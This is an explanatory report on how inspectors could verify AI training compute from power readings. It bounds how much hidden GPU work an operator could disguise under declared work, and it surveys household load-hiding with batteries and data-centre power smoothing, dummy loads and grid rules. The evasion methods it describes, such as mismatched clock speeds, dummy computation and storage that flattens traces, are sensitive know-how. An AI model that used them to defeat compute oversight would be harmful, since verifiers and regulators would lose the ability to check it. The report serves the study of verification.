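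It is easier to compare machines if we measure hidden work in "machines' worth". One machine's worth is the number of operations that the GPU could do in the declared format if it ran at its published top speed for the whole period. If the declared work takes up a share h of that capacity, the energy limit becomes

s × h + b,

where the slope s comes from uncertainty about the declared work and b comes from uncertainty about overhead.

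On the A100, 16-bit operations cost between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ. The cheapest hidden operation, on 8-bit integers, cost 0.51 pJ. This is below the 0.79 pJ in the first experiment because the GPU's standing power is there anyway, and an added operation doesn't increase it. To measure this, the researchers added different amounts of work to otherwise identical ten-second periods and recorded how much the energy rose. The slope is therefore

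s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14.

Overhead varied by 41.2 watts, including an allowance for error in the power counter, and the A100's top speed in 16-bit format is 312 trillion operations a second. So

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) = 0.26.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work leaves at most a share 1 − h of the period free, and an A100 can process 8-bit integers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so the capacity limit is 2 × (1 − h). The operator has to stay within both limits, so the smaller one is the bound.

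| Capacity used by declared work | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound on hidden work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

More declared work gives the operator more cover but leaves less time. The worst case for the verifier is where the limits meet:

2.14h + 0.26 = 2 − 2h, so h = 0.42 and the bound is 2 × 0.58 = 1.16.

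The power reading is consistent with more hidden operations than the GPU could have done in 16-bit format if it had worked on nothing else. The bound can exceed 1 only because the hidden operations use a faster format. If they also had to be 16-bit, it would be 0.66.

Kimpson and colleagues think the 16-bit figure is reasonable for secret training of a frontier model, because 8-bit integers aren't a practical format for that. Their reasoning may not apply to newer chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes training code for NVIDIA's B300 GPUs that can use MXFP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the A100 lacks, so an inspector couldn't assume that hidden training on a B300 would use 16-bit numbers throughout.

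### The amount hidden in an experiment

The bound of 1.16 is an upper limit because it assumes that the operator can achieve the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work at the same time, which may be impossible on a real chip. It also uses the chip's published top speeds. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the bound would be 0.91.

They therefore tested how much work they could hide in practice by comparing pairs of ten-second runs on another A100, with the same declared work in both runs. The honest run used a lot of energy for this work and then sat idle, while the dishonest run used less and put the difference toward hidden calculations. The verifier accepted any run whose energy use was at most three standard deviations above the honest average. The largest hidden load that passed was 0.41 machines' worth, when the declared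 work used about 22% of capacity. The theoretical bound at that level is 0.72.

The worst case for this GPU is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 machines' worth of hidden operations. The lower figure counts all hidden operations, whether or not they are useful. They used about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. In a separate test, an 8-bit layer from a real language model used at least 2.53 pJ per operation. At that rate, the energy used for 0.41 machines' worth of operations would have been enough for only about 0.09. The experiment is strong evidence that operations can't be counted from a power reading, but weaker evidence that an operator could hide 0.41 machines' worth of useful AI work.

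### What would lower the bound

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far the bound would fall if the verifier knew more. The condition in each row is added to those above it.

| Bound, in machines' worth | Added condition | Can a verifier rely on it today? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | The declared work ran, in the declared format | Only with evidence from outside the meter |
| 0.34 | The verifier re-runs the work on its own hardware and knows the monitored chip's clock speed and use of memory | No |
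| 0.071 | Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model layers they tested | It is an assumption about the operator |
| 0.059 | Overhead stays within the range of a GPU already in use | It is an assumption about the machine's state |

By re-running the work, the verifier can measure how much energy it should have used, including the effect of its data. But the verifier measures this at its own clock speed, and the operator may have used another. The difference in voltage could then change the energy by a factor of about 1.5. That would raise the bound back to around 1, so the verifier would have gained almost nothing by re-running the work.

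Inspectors need to verify the GPU's clock speed, but Kimpson and colleagues say that none of three possible methods is ready to use. The GPU could report its speed in a form the operator can't forge, the data centre could lock all its chips to one speed under inspection, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock's radio signal.

The 0.34 bound also assumes that the verifier's hardware and the operator's differ by only about 0.05 pJ per operation. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2 to 3%, which supports that assumption for GPUs of the same model. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, as it might be for hardware from different manufacturers, the bound would be about 0.54.

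The fall to 0.071 comes from ruling out hidden work that uses little energy per operation but is useless. Kimpson and colleagues ran two versions of a layer from Pythia, an open language model, on real text. Each operation used about five times as much energy as the least demanding one they had measured, so the same spare energy would power about a fifth as many. They warn that this isn't a minimum for all useful computing, because an operator's hidden work might use less energy per operation than either version of the layer.

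The last step excludes the low overhead of a GPU that hasn't yet started a program, since a GPU in the middle of a job can't be in that state. Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from overhead, so a trusted direct measurement of overhead would halve the bound to about 0.03.

If these figures held for a whole site, 0.059 machines' worth per GPU would add up to 590 GPUs running at top speed in a data centre with 10,000. The real figure could well be higher, because the operator could spread declared work unevenly to create more room, and Kimpson and colleagues haven't worked out a bound for many GPUs. They also took their readings from the A100's own energy counter. An external meter would include power supplies and cooling, which would make overhead harder to estimate.

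All these bounds use only total energy. The model lets the energy used per operation change freely from moment to moment, so the shape of the power trace can't tighten them. On real chips, the clock and voltage take time to adjust, which limits how quickly the energy per operation can change, so a detailed trace might tighten the bounds.

### Counting GPU-hours

Baker and colleagues describe the lack of a link between power and operations as a core problem for checking how much computing a site has done. A chip may use from less than 1% to about 90% of its arithmetic capacity, depending on the work and how well engineers have programmed it. They suggest that a power reading might give only a "menu of options": one number of operations if the chip was training, another if it was running inference, and so on. The operator would then show results that match one of the options.

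One of their proposals avoids converting power into operations. The meter only has to show how many hours each chip was busy, and the verifier estimates how many hours the declared work needed:

GPU-hours explained = declared operations / (top operations per hour × share of capacity used).

An A100 can do about 1.12 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations an hour. At 50% of capacity, a declared run of 10²⁴ operations would need about 1.8 million GPU-hours. If the chips were busy for 2.5 million GPU-hours, the declared run would leave about 0.7 million unexplained.

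The weak point is the assumption that the operator's software reaches 50% efficiency. If it reached only 40%, the run would have taken 2.2 million hours, and an honest operator would seem to be hiding more than 400,000 of them. But a verifier who allowed for 40% would let an operator who reached 50% use those 400,000 hours for something else. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume efficient software, and suggest offering technical help to honest operators who fall short.

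The comparison also depends on which operations the two sides count. During training, chips often repeat part of the forward pass, which is called recomputation, because storing the results would take too much memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations may all be recomputation, but the meter records their energy either way, and an operator could describe hidden work as recomputation. Baker and colleagues suggest capping recomputation, although a strict cap would make training considerably less efficient.

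### The same training with different data

Everything so far concerns the intensity of computing, or how many operations the machines do. The type of computing shows mostly in how power use changes over time, and its purpose may not show in power use.

Power use, the amount of computation and its purpose can vary independently. A site can train a model at full power or slowly. It can also run a training program without improving the model, as in the current-probe experiment, where one run discarded its updates. The same service can produce very different power traces depending on how people use it. In the inference tests of Wang and colleagues, the timing of requests affected the shape of the trace more than anything else. When requests were sparse or came in bursts, the GPUs fell idle between jobs, and the sharpest changes in power became about twenty times as large.

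An experiment on protein models shows how little may separate a harmless training run from a worrying one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leaving viral proteins out of the training data would make a published model less useful to someone designing a dangerous pathogen. It compared models of the same design trained with and without those proteins, each for 150,000 steps and about 315 billion tokens. The models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting how mutations affect them, at least in the two largest sizes, and about as good as the others on proteins from other organisms.

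For each size of model that Maiwald and colleagues trained, the chips did the same calculations in the same order, on batches of the same size. The two runs should therefore have had nearly identical power patterns and energy use, although the study didn't measure power. Even an inspector who had a perfect meter, and who knew that both runs were training and exactly how many operations each used, could not tell which model had learned about viruses.

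The same applies to language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing certain documents from the training text greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons but barely changed its general knowledge.

Very little computing can also change what a model can be used for. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost abilities by fine-tuning on the missing proteins. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost up to about $80. At the chip's full 700 watts, 20 hours use 14 kilowatt-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s can use that much in about seven seconds, so the fine-tuning would probably not exceed a limit on total computing or be noticeable on the building's meter.

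### Could data values give the purpose away?

Data values affect power, but the experiments suggest that different training data would usually make only a small difference to the power trace. The large reductions in energy came from artificial data, such as matrices full of zeros or with only a few different values. Kimpson and colleagues compared random numbers, numbers resembling those in a real model, and a pattern designed to flip as many bits as possible, and all three used about the same energy per operation. Two ordinary collections of text or proteins would probably differ even less.

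Other causes could easily hide such a small difference. Gregersen and colleagues saw power shift by up to 10 watts when they repeated a test on a different cloud machine with the same model of GPU. To identify the data, a verifier would need recordings of the same model training on each candidate dataset, on nearly identical hardware, and would have to rule out changes in temperature, voltage and software. For now, the effect of data values mainly makes it harder to work out how much computation was done.

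### What close-range measurements have revealed

Physical signals can reveal much more than a building's meter does. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor beside a GPU's power cable and worked out the structure of the neural network the GPU was running. A network processes its input in layers, and the GPU finishes each step before starting the next, so the signal drops briefly between steps. A classifier correctly identified the type of step for about 97% of the readings. The method recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks.

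This needed favourable conditions. The sensor was within millimetres of the cable and took 47,000 readings a second. Maia and colleagues knew the size of the input and ran enough inputs at once to produce a strong signal. They had trained the classifier on 500 other networks running on the same model of GPU with the same software. It worked almost as well on a second GPU of that model, but accuracy could be poor on an older GPU that was missing from the training data. Each measurement covered one GPU running one network, which is much easier to classify than many chips on a shared supply.

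An inspector with a probe on every GPU might meet some of these conditions, and could use the method to check that an operator was running the declared type of model. The method wouldn't help the inspector determine the computation's purpose. Maia and colleagues found that their signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not on the data's values. This is compatible with the power differences that Gregersen and colleagues measured, because the height of the signal can change while the order and length of the steps stay the same.

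A verifier has to look at the data and code to judge a computation's purpose. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task, which the verifier could do on a secured computer to protect the operator's secrets. The verifier might check whether the words in a dataset occur about as often as expected, trace samples back to public sources, or have an AI model search for harmful material. These checks have weaknesses. For example, someone could plant a hidden message in a public dataset before the operator downloads it.

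## Hiding household electricity use with batteries and controllable appliances

Smart meters send utilities readings from which a program can recognise appliances. *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2024) lists 20 kinds of private information that researchers believe such readings can reveal, including when people sleep, how many live in the house and which television channel they watch. Since about 2010, engineers have designed methods of load hiding, in which customers protect this information by changing the power that their house draws from the grid.

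Encrypting the readings doesn't help a customer who distrusts the utility itself. Adding noise to the reported readings would make bills inaccurate. It also might not work, because the utility or an eavesdropper could put another sensor outside the house, as Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2018) note in *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering*. Load hiding works against any meter because it changes the current itself. If an inspector metered a data centre's supply, the operator would have the same reason to use load hiding.

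### What a battery does to the reading

With a battery between the meter and the appliances, the meter records

metered load = demand + battery charging,

where demand is what the appliances draw, and charging is negative when the battery supplies power. The battery can store only so much energy, and it can charge or discharge only so fast.

Suppose a house draws 0.5 kilowatts and a battery keeps the meter reading at a steady 1 kilowatt by charging at 0.5 kilowatts. When someone switches on a 2.7-kilowatt kettle, demand rises to 3.2 kilowatts, and the battery supplies 2.2 kilowatts so that the meter still shows 1. After three minutes the battery has supplied 0.11 kilowatt-hours, which it regains in about 13 minutes once the kettle is off.

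A battery's power limit can matter more than its capacity. Giaconi and colleagues say that 4-kilowatt-hour home batteries can sustain only 1 to 2 kilowatts. If the battery supplies 2 kilowatts, the meter still records the remaining 0.2 kilowatts of the kettle's demand. Using the battery now also affects what it can hide later, because an empty battery has to recharge.

### Holding the load level

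In *Privacy for Smart Meters* (2010), Kalogridis, Efthymiou and colleagues proposed using a home battery to hide which appliances were running. Their rule, known as best effort, is to keep the metered load at its most recent value for as long as the battery can. When the battery is full, empty or unable to charge or discharge fast enough, the metered load changes, and the rule then applies to the new value.

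The new value depends on how much power the house was drawing at that moment, so each change reveals something about the household's use. Kalogridis and colleagues also judged privacy only by the changes in the load. Varodayan and Khisti object in *Smart Meter Privacy Using a Rechargeable Battery* that this assumes the utility ignores slower patterns.

*Protecting Consumer Privacy from Electric Load Monitoring* (McLaughlin, McDaniel and Aiello, 2011) instead describes a controller that sets a target level in advance, based on the home's past use. If the battery runs low, the controller raises or lowers the target to the battery's fastest charging rate until the battery has recovered. If the battery is full and demand is low, the controller sets the target just below demand, so the battery slowly empties. After each recovery, it adjusts the normal target.

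They simulated this on one-second readings from four homes, covering 29 to 61 days each, with a 6 kilowatt-hour battery that cost about $1,000. Hart's method recognises appliances by pairs of equal rises and falls in power use, and they reported that only 1.1 to 5.9 useful pairs a day remained visible.

That count leaves out pairs smaller than about 60 watts. McLaughlin and colleagues argue that a battery could easily imitate such small changes, but they didn't simulate this. With the small pairs included, their figures give about 90 to 260 exposed pairs a day. That is still only 2 to 5% of the original number, but it would give a patient observer much more data.

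The larger exposed pairs came from appliances that needed more power than the battery could supply, or from times when the battery was recharging. The daily pattern also remained visible, including when people were likely at home. McLaughlin and colleagues estimated that the batteries would wear out in one or two years. In *Privacy Measures and Storage Technologies for Battery-Based Load Hiding* (2020), Arzamasov, Schwerdt and colleagues consider lead-acid batteries like these unsuitable, because frequent cycling at partial charge can make them fail early, and recommend a type of lithium-ion battery instead.

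### Rounding the load to steps

A smaller battery can hide details without flattening the whole load. *Minimizing private data disclosures in the smart grid* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2012) introduced stepping algorithms, which round demand up or down to a multiple of the battery's maximum charging rate.

If a house draws 1.3 kilowatts and has a battery that can charge or discharge at up to 1 kilowatt, the meter can show 1 kilowatt while the battery supplies 0.3, or 2 kilowatts while the battery takes in 0.7. A 94-watt fridge can switch on without changing either reading. But if the meter shows 1 kilowatt and a kettle raises demand to 4, the reading has to jump by at least 2. An observer can tell that something large has started but can't work out its exact power from the jump.

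The algorithms differ in how they choose between rounding up and rounding down. One keeps the metered load constant whenever it can. Another charges the battery until it is full and then discharges it until it is empty, which reduces wear. A third chooses at random, with discharging more likely the fuller the battery is.

### Hiding whether anyone is home

Burglars may care less about which appliance is running than about whether the house is empty. Chen, Irwin and colleagues (2014), in *Combined Heat and Privacy*, tested whether batteries could hide that. Their detector assumed that someone was home when the average, variability or range of the power exceeded its usual night-time value. They ran it on one home's readings for one day, with and without simulated batteries:

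| Load seen by the meter | Battery | Time classified correctly | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 88% | 0.78 |
| Steady target | 6 kilowatt-hours | 85% | 0.74 |
| Stepped levels | 0.5 kilowatt-hours | 67% | 0.42 |

A correlation score of 1 means perfect detection, and 0 means no better than guessing. The larger battery hardly helped, because it tended to run out during the long periods of high demand when people are home. The stepping algorithm did better with a twelfth of the capacity, but the overall daily pattern of electricity use was still visible. Chen and colleagues estimated that the larger battery would cost $708 a year, about 50% more than an average US home's electricity bill.

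One proposal uses an electric water heater, which many homes already have. A typical one uses 13.5 kilowatt-hours a day, more than twice the capacity of the larger battery, and when it heats the water matters little. The heater can't return electricity to the house, so it can't remove peaks in demand, but the controller can use it to raise low demand to a modest minimum. When the house is empty, the controller also varies the heater's power to replay patterns recorded from the home's own appliances, slightly altered each time.

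In a simulated week at the same home, this lowered the detector's score from 0.44 to 0.045, close to the score for guessing, and the home didn't run out of hot water. It should add nothing to the electricity bill, because the heater uses the same energy, only at different times.

But the water can store only a limited amount of heat. Based on the figures Chen and colleagues use, heating a full 50-gallon tank from cold takes about 8 kilowatt-hours. If nobody then uses any hot water, the heater will run very little, so a long holiday would probably still be visible in the meter data. The controller also needs data on when the house is empty, which the prototype got by tracking the residents' phones. This tracking records their movements more precisely than the meter does.

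### Measuring the leak in bits

Each of these tests measures privacy against one kind of observer. A more general approach is to ask how much the metered load could tell anyone about the demand, whatever method they used. The usual measure is mutual information, in bits. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Per reading,

leakage = randomness in the metered load − randomness added by the battery.

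Varodayan and Khisti calculated this for a highly simplified house. In each time step, the appliances draw either 0 or 1 unit of energy with equal probability. The battery can hold 1 unit, and the meter can show only 0 or 1. When demand is 0, an empty battery can charge or stay idle. When demand is 1, a full battery can discharge or stay idle. In the other two cases, the battery must stay idle, so the meter shows the actual demand.

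Here is what the meter would show for one sequence of demand, starting with an empty battery:

| Battery rule | Metered load over eight steps | Leakage per step |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the battery (same as demand) | 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 bit |
| Charge or discharge whenever possible | 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 | 1 bit |
| Best effort | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 | 0.68 bits |
| Toss a coin whenever there is a choice | 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 | 0.50 bits |

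Using the battery as much as possible hides nothing, because the metered load is then the household's demand delayed by one time step. An observer who knows the battery is used this way can recover all of the demand.

Best effort produces the smoothest trace. On average, its metered load changes once every four steps, half as often as the demand. But the rule is deterministic, so all 0.68 bits in the metered load come from the appliances.

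With the coin-toss rule, the metered load changes as often as the demand does but reveals less about it. The readings look like a series of fair coin tosses, so each contains 1 bit of randomness. The battery has a choice half the time, so its tosses supply an average of 0.5 bits. The remaining 0.5 bits come from the demand, which is 26% less than with best effort. Varodayan and Khisti found the same 26% advantage for a random rule when the appliances were on 89% of the time.

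Real homes are harder to analyse because their demand has many levels and each reading depends on earlier ones. For demand that is independent from one step to the next, *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery* (2015) gives an exact formula for the lowest possible leakage and the battery rule that achieves it. When demand depends on the previous step, finding the best rule requires dynamic programming, an optimisation procedure. Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor added a renewable source, such as solar panels, in *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* (2017). They found formulas for batteries with zero or unlimited capacity, but had to calculate the results for ordinary batteries numerically.

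*Differentially Private Smart Metering with Battery Recharging* (Backes and Meiser, 2012) also uses randomness. The battery adds noise to the household's consumption to give a provable privacy guarantee.

### Scores that disagree

The best method for a real home is difficult to identify. Arzamasov, Schwerdt and colleagues compared seven versions of the battery algorithms on 37 load records with four sets of battery specifications, and scored the results with 25 privacy measures. Every version came first on at least one measure, and six of the seven came last on at least one.

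Arzamasov and Böhm later ran seven tests on 25 privacy measures. They checked, for example, whether a measure indicates more privacy when the load contains more noise, and the least privacy when the load is unaltered. Only five measures passed at least six tests. McLaughlin and colleagues had used two of the other 20 alongside their count of exposed pairs. One compares the number of load changes with and without the battery, and the other compares the randomness of those changes.

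Arzamasov and Böhm also simulated a house with four appliances, each with its own range of power. One disguise replaced every reading with a random value from the whole range. Another only swapped the ranges of two appliances, so anyone who knew about the swap could still tell which appliance was on. The two disguises scored almost the same on a privacy measure based on correlation. Mutual information was 0.04 bits for the random values and 2 bits for the swap, which is exactly enough to identify one appliance out of four.

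The version of mutual information that did well in this test can be badly misleading because it compares each reading only with the demand at the same moment. In the two-level house, the rule that delays the demand by one step leaks everything, but this measure would show no leak because each reading is unrelated to the demand at that moment. Detecting the leak requires comparing the whole sequences.

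The practical tests have a similar weakness, because their detection methods weren't designed to account for a battery. McLaughlin and colleagues counted pairs of steps, and Chen and colleagues used fixed thresholds. Neither trained a neural network on disguised readings. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that a program designed for their algorithm could almost certainly recover more, although they didn't know how. In the GPU experiments, classifiers became much better at detecting disguises after training on examples of them. A utility could do something similar with meter readings and appliance records from homes that used the same battery algorithm. Mutual information, properly calculated, sets an upper limit on what even such a program could recover, which is a good reason to prefer it to a test against one detector.

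### A computer that disguises its own power

A computer can disguise its power use without a battery. *Maya* (2019) presents a system that protects a computer's users from someone trying to use its power readings to work out what they are running. A feedback controller repeatedly compares the computer's power with a target and makes adjustments to bring the two together. The protected program needs no changes.

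A constant target would hide the program's activity but make it obvious that something was being hidden. *Maya* therefore keeps changing the target, so that the power use looks like that of a running program but is unrelated to what the real program is doing. The controller can be privileged software or simple hardware. The researchers built it in software on two multiprocessor machines and report that it was very effective at falsifying the activity.

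A household with a battery can disguise its power use with little disruption. Without energy storage, a computer can lower its power only by doing less work at that moment, and can raise it only by doing extra work. A program that needs full power most of the time will therefore finish later if the target power level is often low. This delay matters less to someone protecting a password or their browsing than to someone with months of computing to do.

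### Short events and monthly totals

Hiding a short event takes little storage because the event involves little energy. The kettle in the example needed 0.11 kilowatt-hours from the battery, less than 2% of the capacity that McLaughlin and colleagues simulated. Faster changes need even less. The small computing cluster in the earlier example, which alternates between 100 and 70 kilowatts once a second, would need to store less than 2 watt-hours in each cycle for its power use to appear constant, if the storage could respond quickly enough.

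A battery can't hide total energy use over long periods. Ignoring losses, the metered total can differ from the true total by at most the battery's capacity, whatever the controller does. In the two-level example, the metered load adds up to five units under all four rules. McLaughlin and colleagues cite an average of 920 kilowatt-hours a month for a US home. A 6-kilowatt-hour battery could change that home's total for one day by about 20%, but its total for a month by less than 1%. Battery losses raise the metered total slightly, so they can't hide heavy use either.

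A household can hide its long-term total only by using less electricity or wasting some. Chen and colleagues point out that wasting electricity can be comparable in price to using batteries. At the 12 cents a kilowatt-hour they assume, the $708 annual cost of the larger battery would buy about 16 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly half of what an average US home uses. A household could turn that electricity into heat on days when it uses little, so that they look like days of heavy use, but it couldn't make a month of heavy use look lighter this way.

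## Power smoothing and dummy loads in AI data centres

Synchronised training causes swings in power demand that can disturb the grid and damage equipment, so the operator of a large training cluster may have to flatten its demand. Engineers call this power smoothing. Households that disguise their demand with a battery usually do so for privacy, but a cluster operator may need smoothing even with nothing to hide. Smoothing can also remove the periodic pattern that a spectral detector uses.

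The data-centre industry first noticed the swings in 2023, when the first very large training clusters came online, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

### How a training run can disturb the grid

Mughees and colleagues note that Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100 GPUs. At 700 watts each, those chips could draw about 11 megawatts. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a newer cluster with about 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips and a power budget of 150 megawatts. If most of a cluster like this works on one training run, its demand can change by tens of megawatts in every step.

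*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, includes power readings from a large run on H100s. Most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second (Hz). Parts of the grid have natural frequencies in the same range, and regular changes in load at one of these frequencies can make an oscillation grow, just as well-timed pushes make a swing go higher.

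Power swings below about 1 Hz can make whole regions of the grid oscillate against each other over long transmission lines. Swings between 1 and 2.5 Hz can do the same to generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants. From about 7 Hz upwards, they can twist the shaft of a steam turbine back and forth until the metal weakens or breaks.

Choukse and colleagues give the example of an unstable generating unit in Florida, whose power swung by about 200 megawatts in January 2019. The oscillation it started ended only when the unit's operators disconnected it. The event caused no serious disruption, but a large training run could produce a bigger swing. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* simulated two North American grids and found that both larger sites and spreading data centres across the grid could make oscillations worse.

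### Dummy work and power floors

One way to fill the dips is to run extra work on the GPUs. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each GPU and multiplies matrices when the training job uses the GPU less. It can raise the GPU's power to its rated maximum. Firefly slowed training by less than 5%, but it needed many processor cores to handle readings taken every millisecond. It discards the results of the multiplications, so the energy they use is wasted.

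Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program for the company's cloud that reacts within about five milliseconds. Speed matters because power still dips if the dummy work starts late, and the dummy work delays training if it stops late.

The cluster with 83,000 GB200s continuously runs a dummy program that reduces its load when the training job is using the chip. The program can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that the program completely removed the training pulses from the power trace of a region-scale cluster. But the cluster's routine rack readings are one-second averages that its software logs every few seconds. If the trace came from those readings, a faint pulse about once a second could have remained without showing up.

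NVIDIA has also built smoothing into the GB200. The operator can limit how fast a chip's power rises or falls and set a power floor for the duration of a job. When training would draw less power than the floor, the chip uses extra power to stay at it. Choukse and colleagues simulated this on their recorded trace and found that a floor at 90% of rated power raised energy use by 10.5%.

The GB200 allows a power floor of at most 90%, and short peaks can reach 110% of rated power, so a swing of at least 20% of rated power remains. The floor alone wouldn't be enough if a utility allowed a 100-megawatt training run to vary by only 10 megawatts.

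The feature also wears out with use. Oracle says it lasts one to two years and isn't a practical long-term solution, while Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Both have a stake in the question, since Oracle is describing its own alternative and some of Choukse's co-authors work for NVIDIA.

### Storage in the rack

Storage smooths the power trace without wasting much energy. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes rack power supplies in which capacitors take up about half the space. The capacitors charge when the GPUs draw little power and discharge when the GPUs draw a lot. In a test during language model training, they cut the peak draw from the grid by 30%.

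The capacitors hold 65 joules per GPU, which isn't much. Suppose a GPU draws 1,000 watts for 0.7 seconds and 700 watts for 0.3 seconds, or 910 watts on average. To make its demand look constant, the capacitors must supply

(1,000 − 910) × 0.7 = 63 joules

in each step. They would be just large enough, if they could use all their stored energy. A step six times as long would need six times the storage, and so would let much of the swing through. Deeper dips would also exceed the limit. The largest models can take several seconds per step, so rack capacitors may smooth medium-sized runs better than the very largest ones.

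The same racks can limit power at the start of a job and raise it gradually. If a job stops suddenly, the GPUs keep drawing power in case the job resumes, then slowly reduce their draw.

A battery for the whole site can store far more energy than storage in the racks, but Choukse and colleagues prefer rack storage because a site battery would leave the equipment between it and the racks exposed to power swings. They suggest adding site batteries for even larger clusters in future.

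### The storage needed for a 100-megawatt site

Take the small cluster from the earlier examples and make it a thousand times larger. It draws 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds and 70 megawatts for 0.3 seconds, so its average is 91 megawatts. For the grid meter to show a constant 91, the storage must do the following once a second:

- discharge at 100 − 91 = 9 megawatts for 0.7 seconds, which is 6.3 megajoules or 1.75 kilowatt-hours
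- charge at 91 − 70 = 21 megawatts for 0.3 seconds, which is also 1.75 kilowatt-hours.

The home battery that McLaughlin and colleagues simulated held more than three times as much energy as this storage would need to, but it couldn't charge at anything like 21 megawatts. The operator would therefore mostly be paying for power electronics. The storage would go through 86,400 cycles a day, with about 151 megawatt-hours passing through it. A 10% loss would waste 15 megawatt-hours a day, or 0.7% of the site's consumption. Filling the same dips with dummy work would raise average demand from 91 to 100 megawatts, which is 9.9% more energy.

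A store this small couldn't cover a longer pause. If the run stopped for 30 seconds to save its work and demand fell to 25 megawatts, the store would have to absorb 66 megawatts throughout, a total of 550 kilowatt-hours. Starting or ending the run would require even more storage. Choukse and colleagues think such events are too rare to justify the extra storage, so they suggest using rack storage for the regular swings and having the GPUs use extra power when the storage reaches its limit.

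Hiding a day's total energy use would take more than a million times as much energy as hiding the rhythm. The site uses 91 × 24 = 2,184 megawatt-hours a day. A battery would have to supply all of it to make one day of training look like a day with the site switched off, and would then need to recharge.

| Method | Extra energy | Effect on the facility meter's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy computation | About 10% to fill the dips in the example | Can be nearly flat if the program reacts quickly |
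| Power floor in the GPU | 10.5% in a simulation with a 90% floor | Shallower dips |
| Ramp limits in the GPU | Depends on how often jobs start and stop | Gradual starts and stops |
| Rack storage | Storage losses only | Removes fast swings, but long steps and pauses can remain |
| Site battery | Storage losses only | Could be flat for minutes or hours, depending on its size |

### What grid operators required in 2026

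Grid operators have different smoothing rules, and some of their limits would leave the repeating power swings of AI training unchanged. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2026) compared established and draft rules in North America and Europe. Denmark's Energinet limits changes in a large load to 60 megawatts a minute. Finland's Fingrid sets an adjustable limit of at most 50 megawatts a minute. France's RTE and the Southwest Power Pool in the United States decide case by case.

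Limits like these mainly restrict slow changes. The 100-megawatt site averages 91 megawatts over every full minute, so a rule applied to one-minute averages wouldn't stop it from swinging by 30 megawatts every second. The rule would affect the start and end of a run. At a limit of 60 megawatts a minute, going from 25 to 91 megawatts would take just over a minute.

ESIG recommends that grid operators prohibit large loads from causing oscillations and encourage them to smooth their demand on site. If some cycling remains, the grid operator could restrict it at the frequencies most dangerous for its grid. Choukse and colleagues give an example specification that limits fluctuations between 0.1 and 20 Hz. That range contains the whole band searched by Kimpson and colleagues' tracker, so a data centre that complied would also be harder to track.

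In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, issued its most urgent type of alert about data centres and cryptocurrency mines. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the alert carries no penalty for those that fail to act.

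Some of the actions would produce useful evidence for a verifier. NERC wants grid planners to ask what each site is for, including how much of its work is AI training, inference or mining, and to do a new review if a mine is converted into an AI training site. It also wants transmission owners to install recorders that capture how these sites behave during disturbances. ESIG recommends that site owners record at least 100 readings a second and keep them for 20 days. That rate is 50 times the tracker's minimum, although the records would belong to the operator.

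Much of the other rule-making addresses a separate problem, in which data centres disconnect all at once after a brief fault. In July 2026 a fault in Northern Virginia caused the sudden loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre load, according to Mughees and colleagues. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, has proposed rules on how large electronic loads must ride through voltage and frequency disturbances. Its *ROS Report* (2026) records an April recommendation to approve them, subject to a decision by the state's utility commission. In June, Fingrid began applying new technical requirements to large sites connected directly to Finland's transmission grid.

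### What a flat trace still reveals

Smoothing affects some conclusions from a power trace much more than others. Energy storage can't hide heavy use for long, but dummy work can make idle GPUs look busy. NVIDIA's racks run dummy work briefly whenever a job stops.

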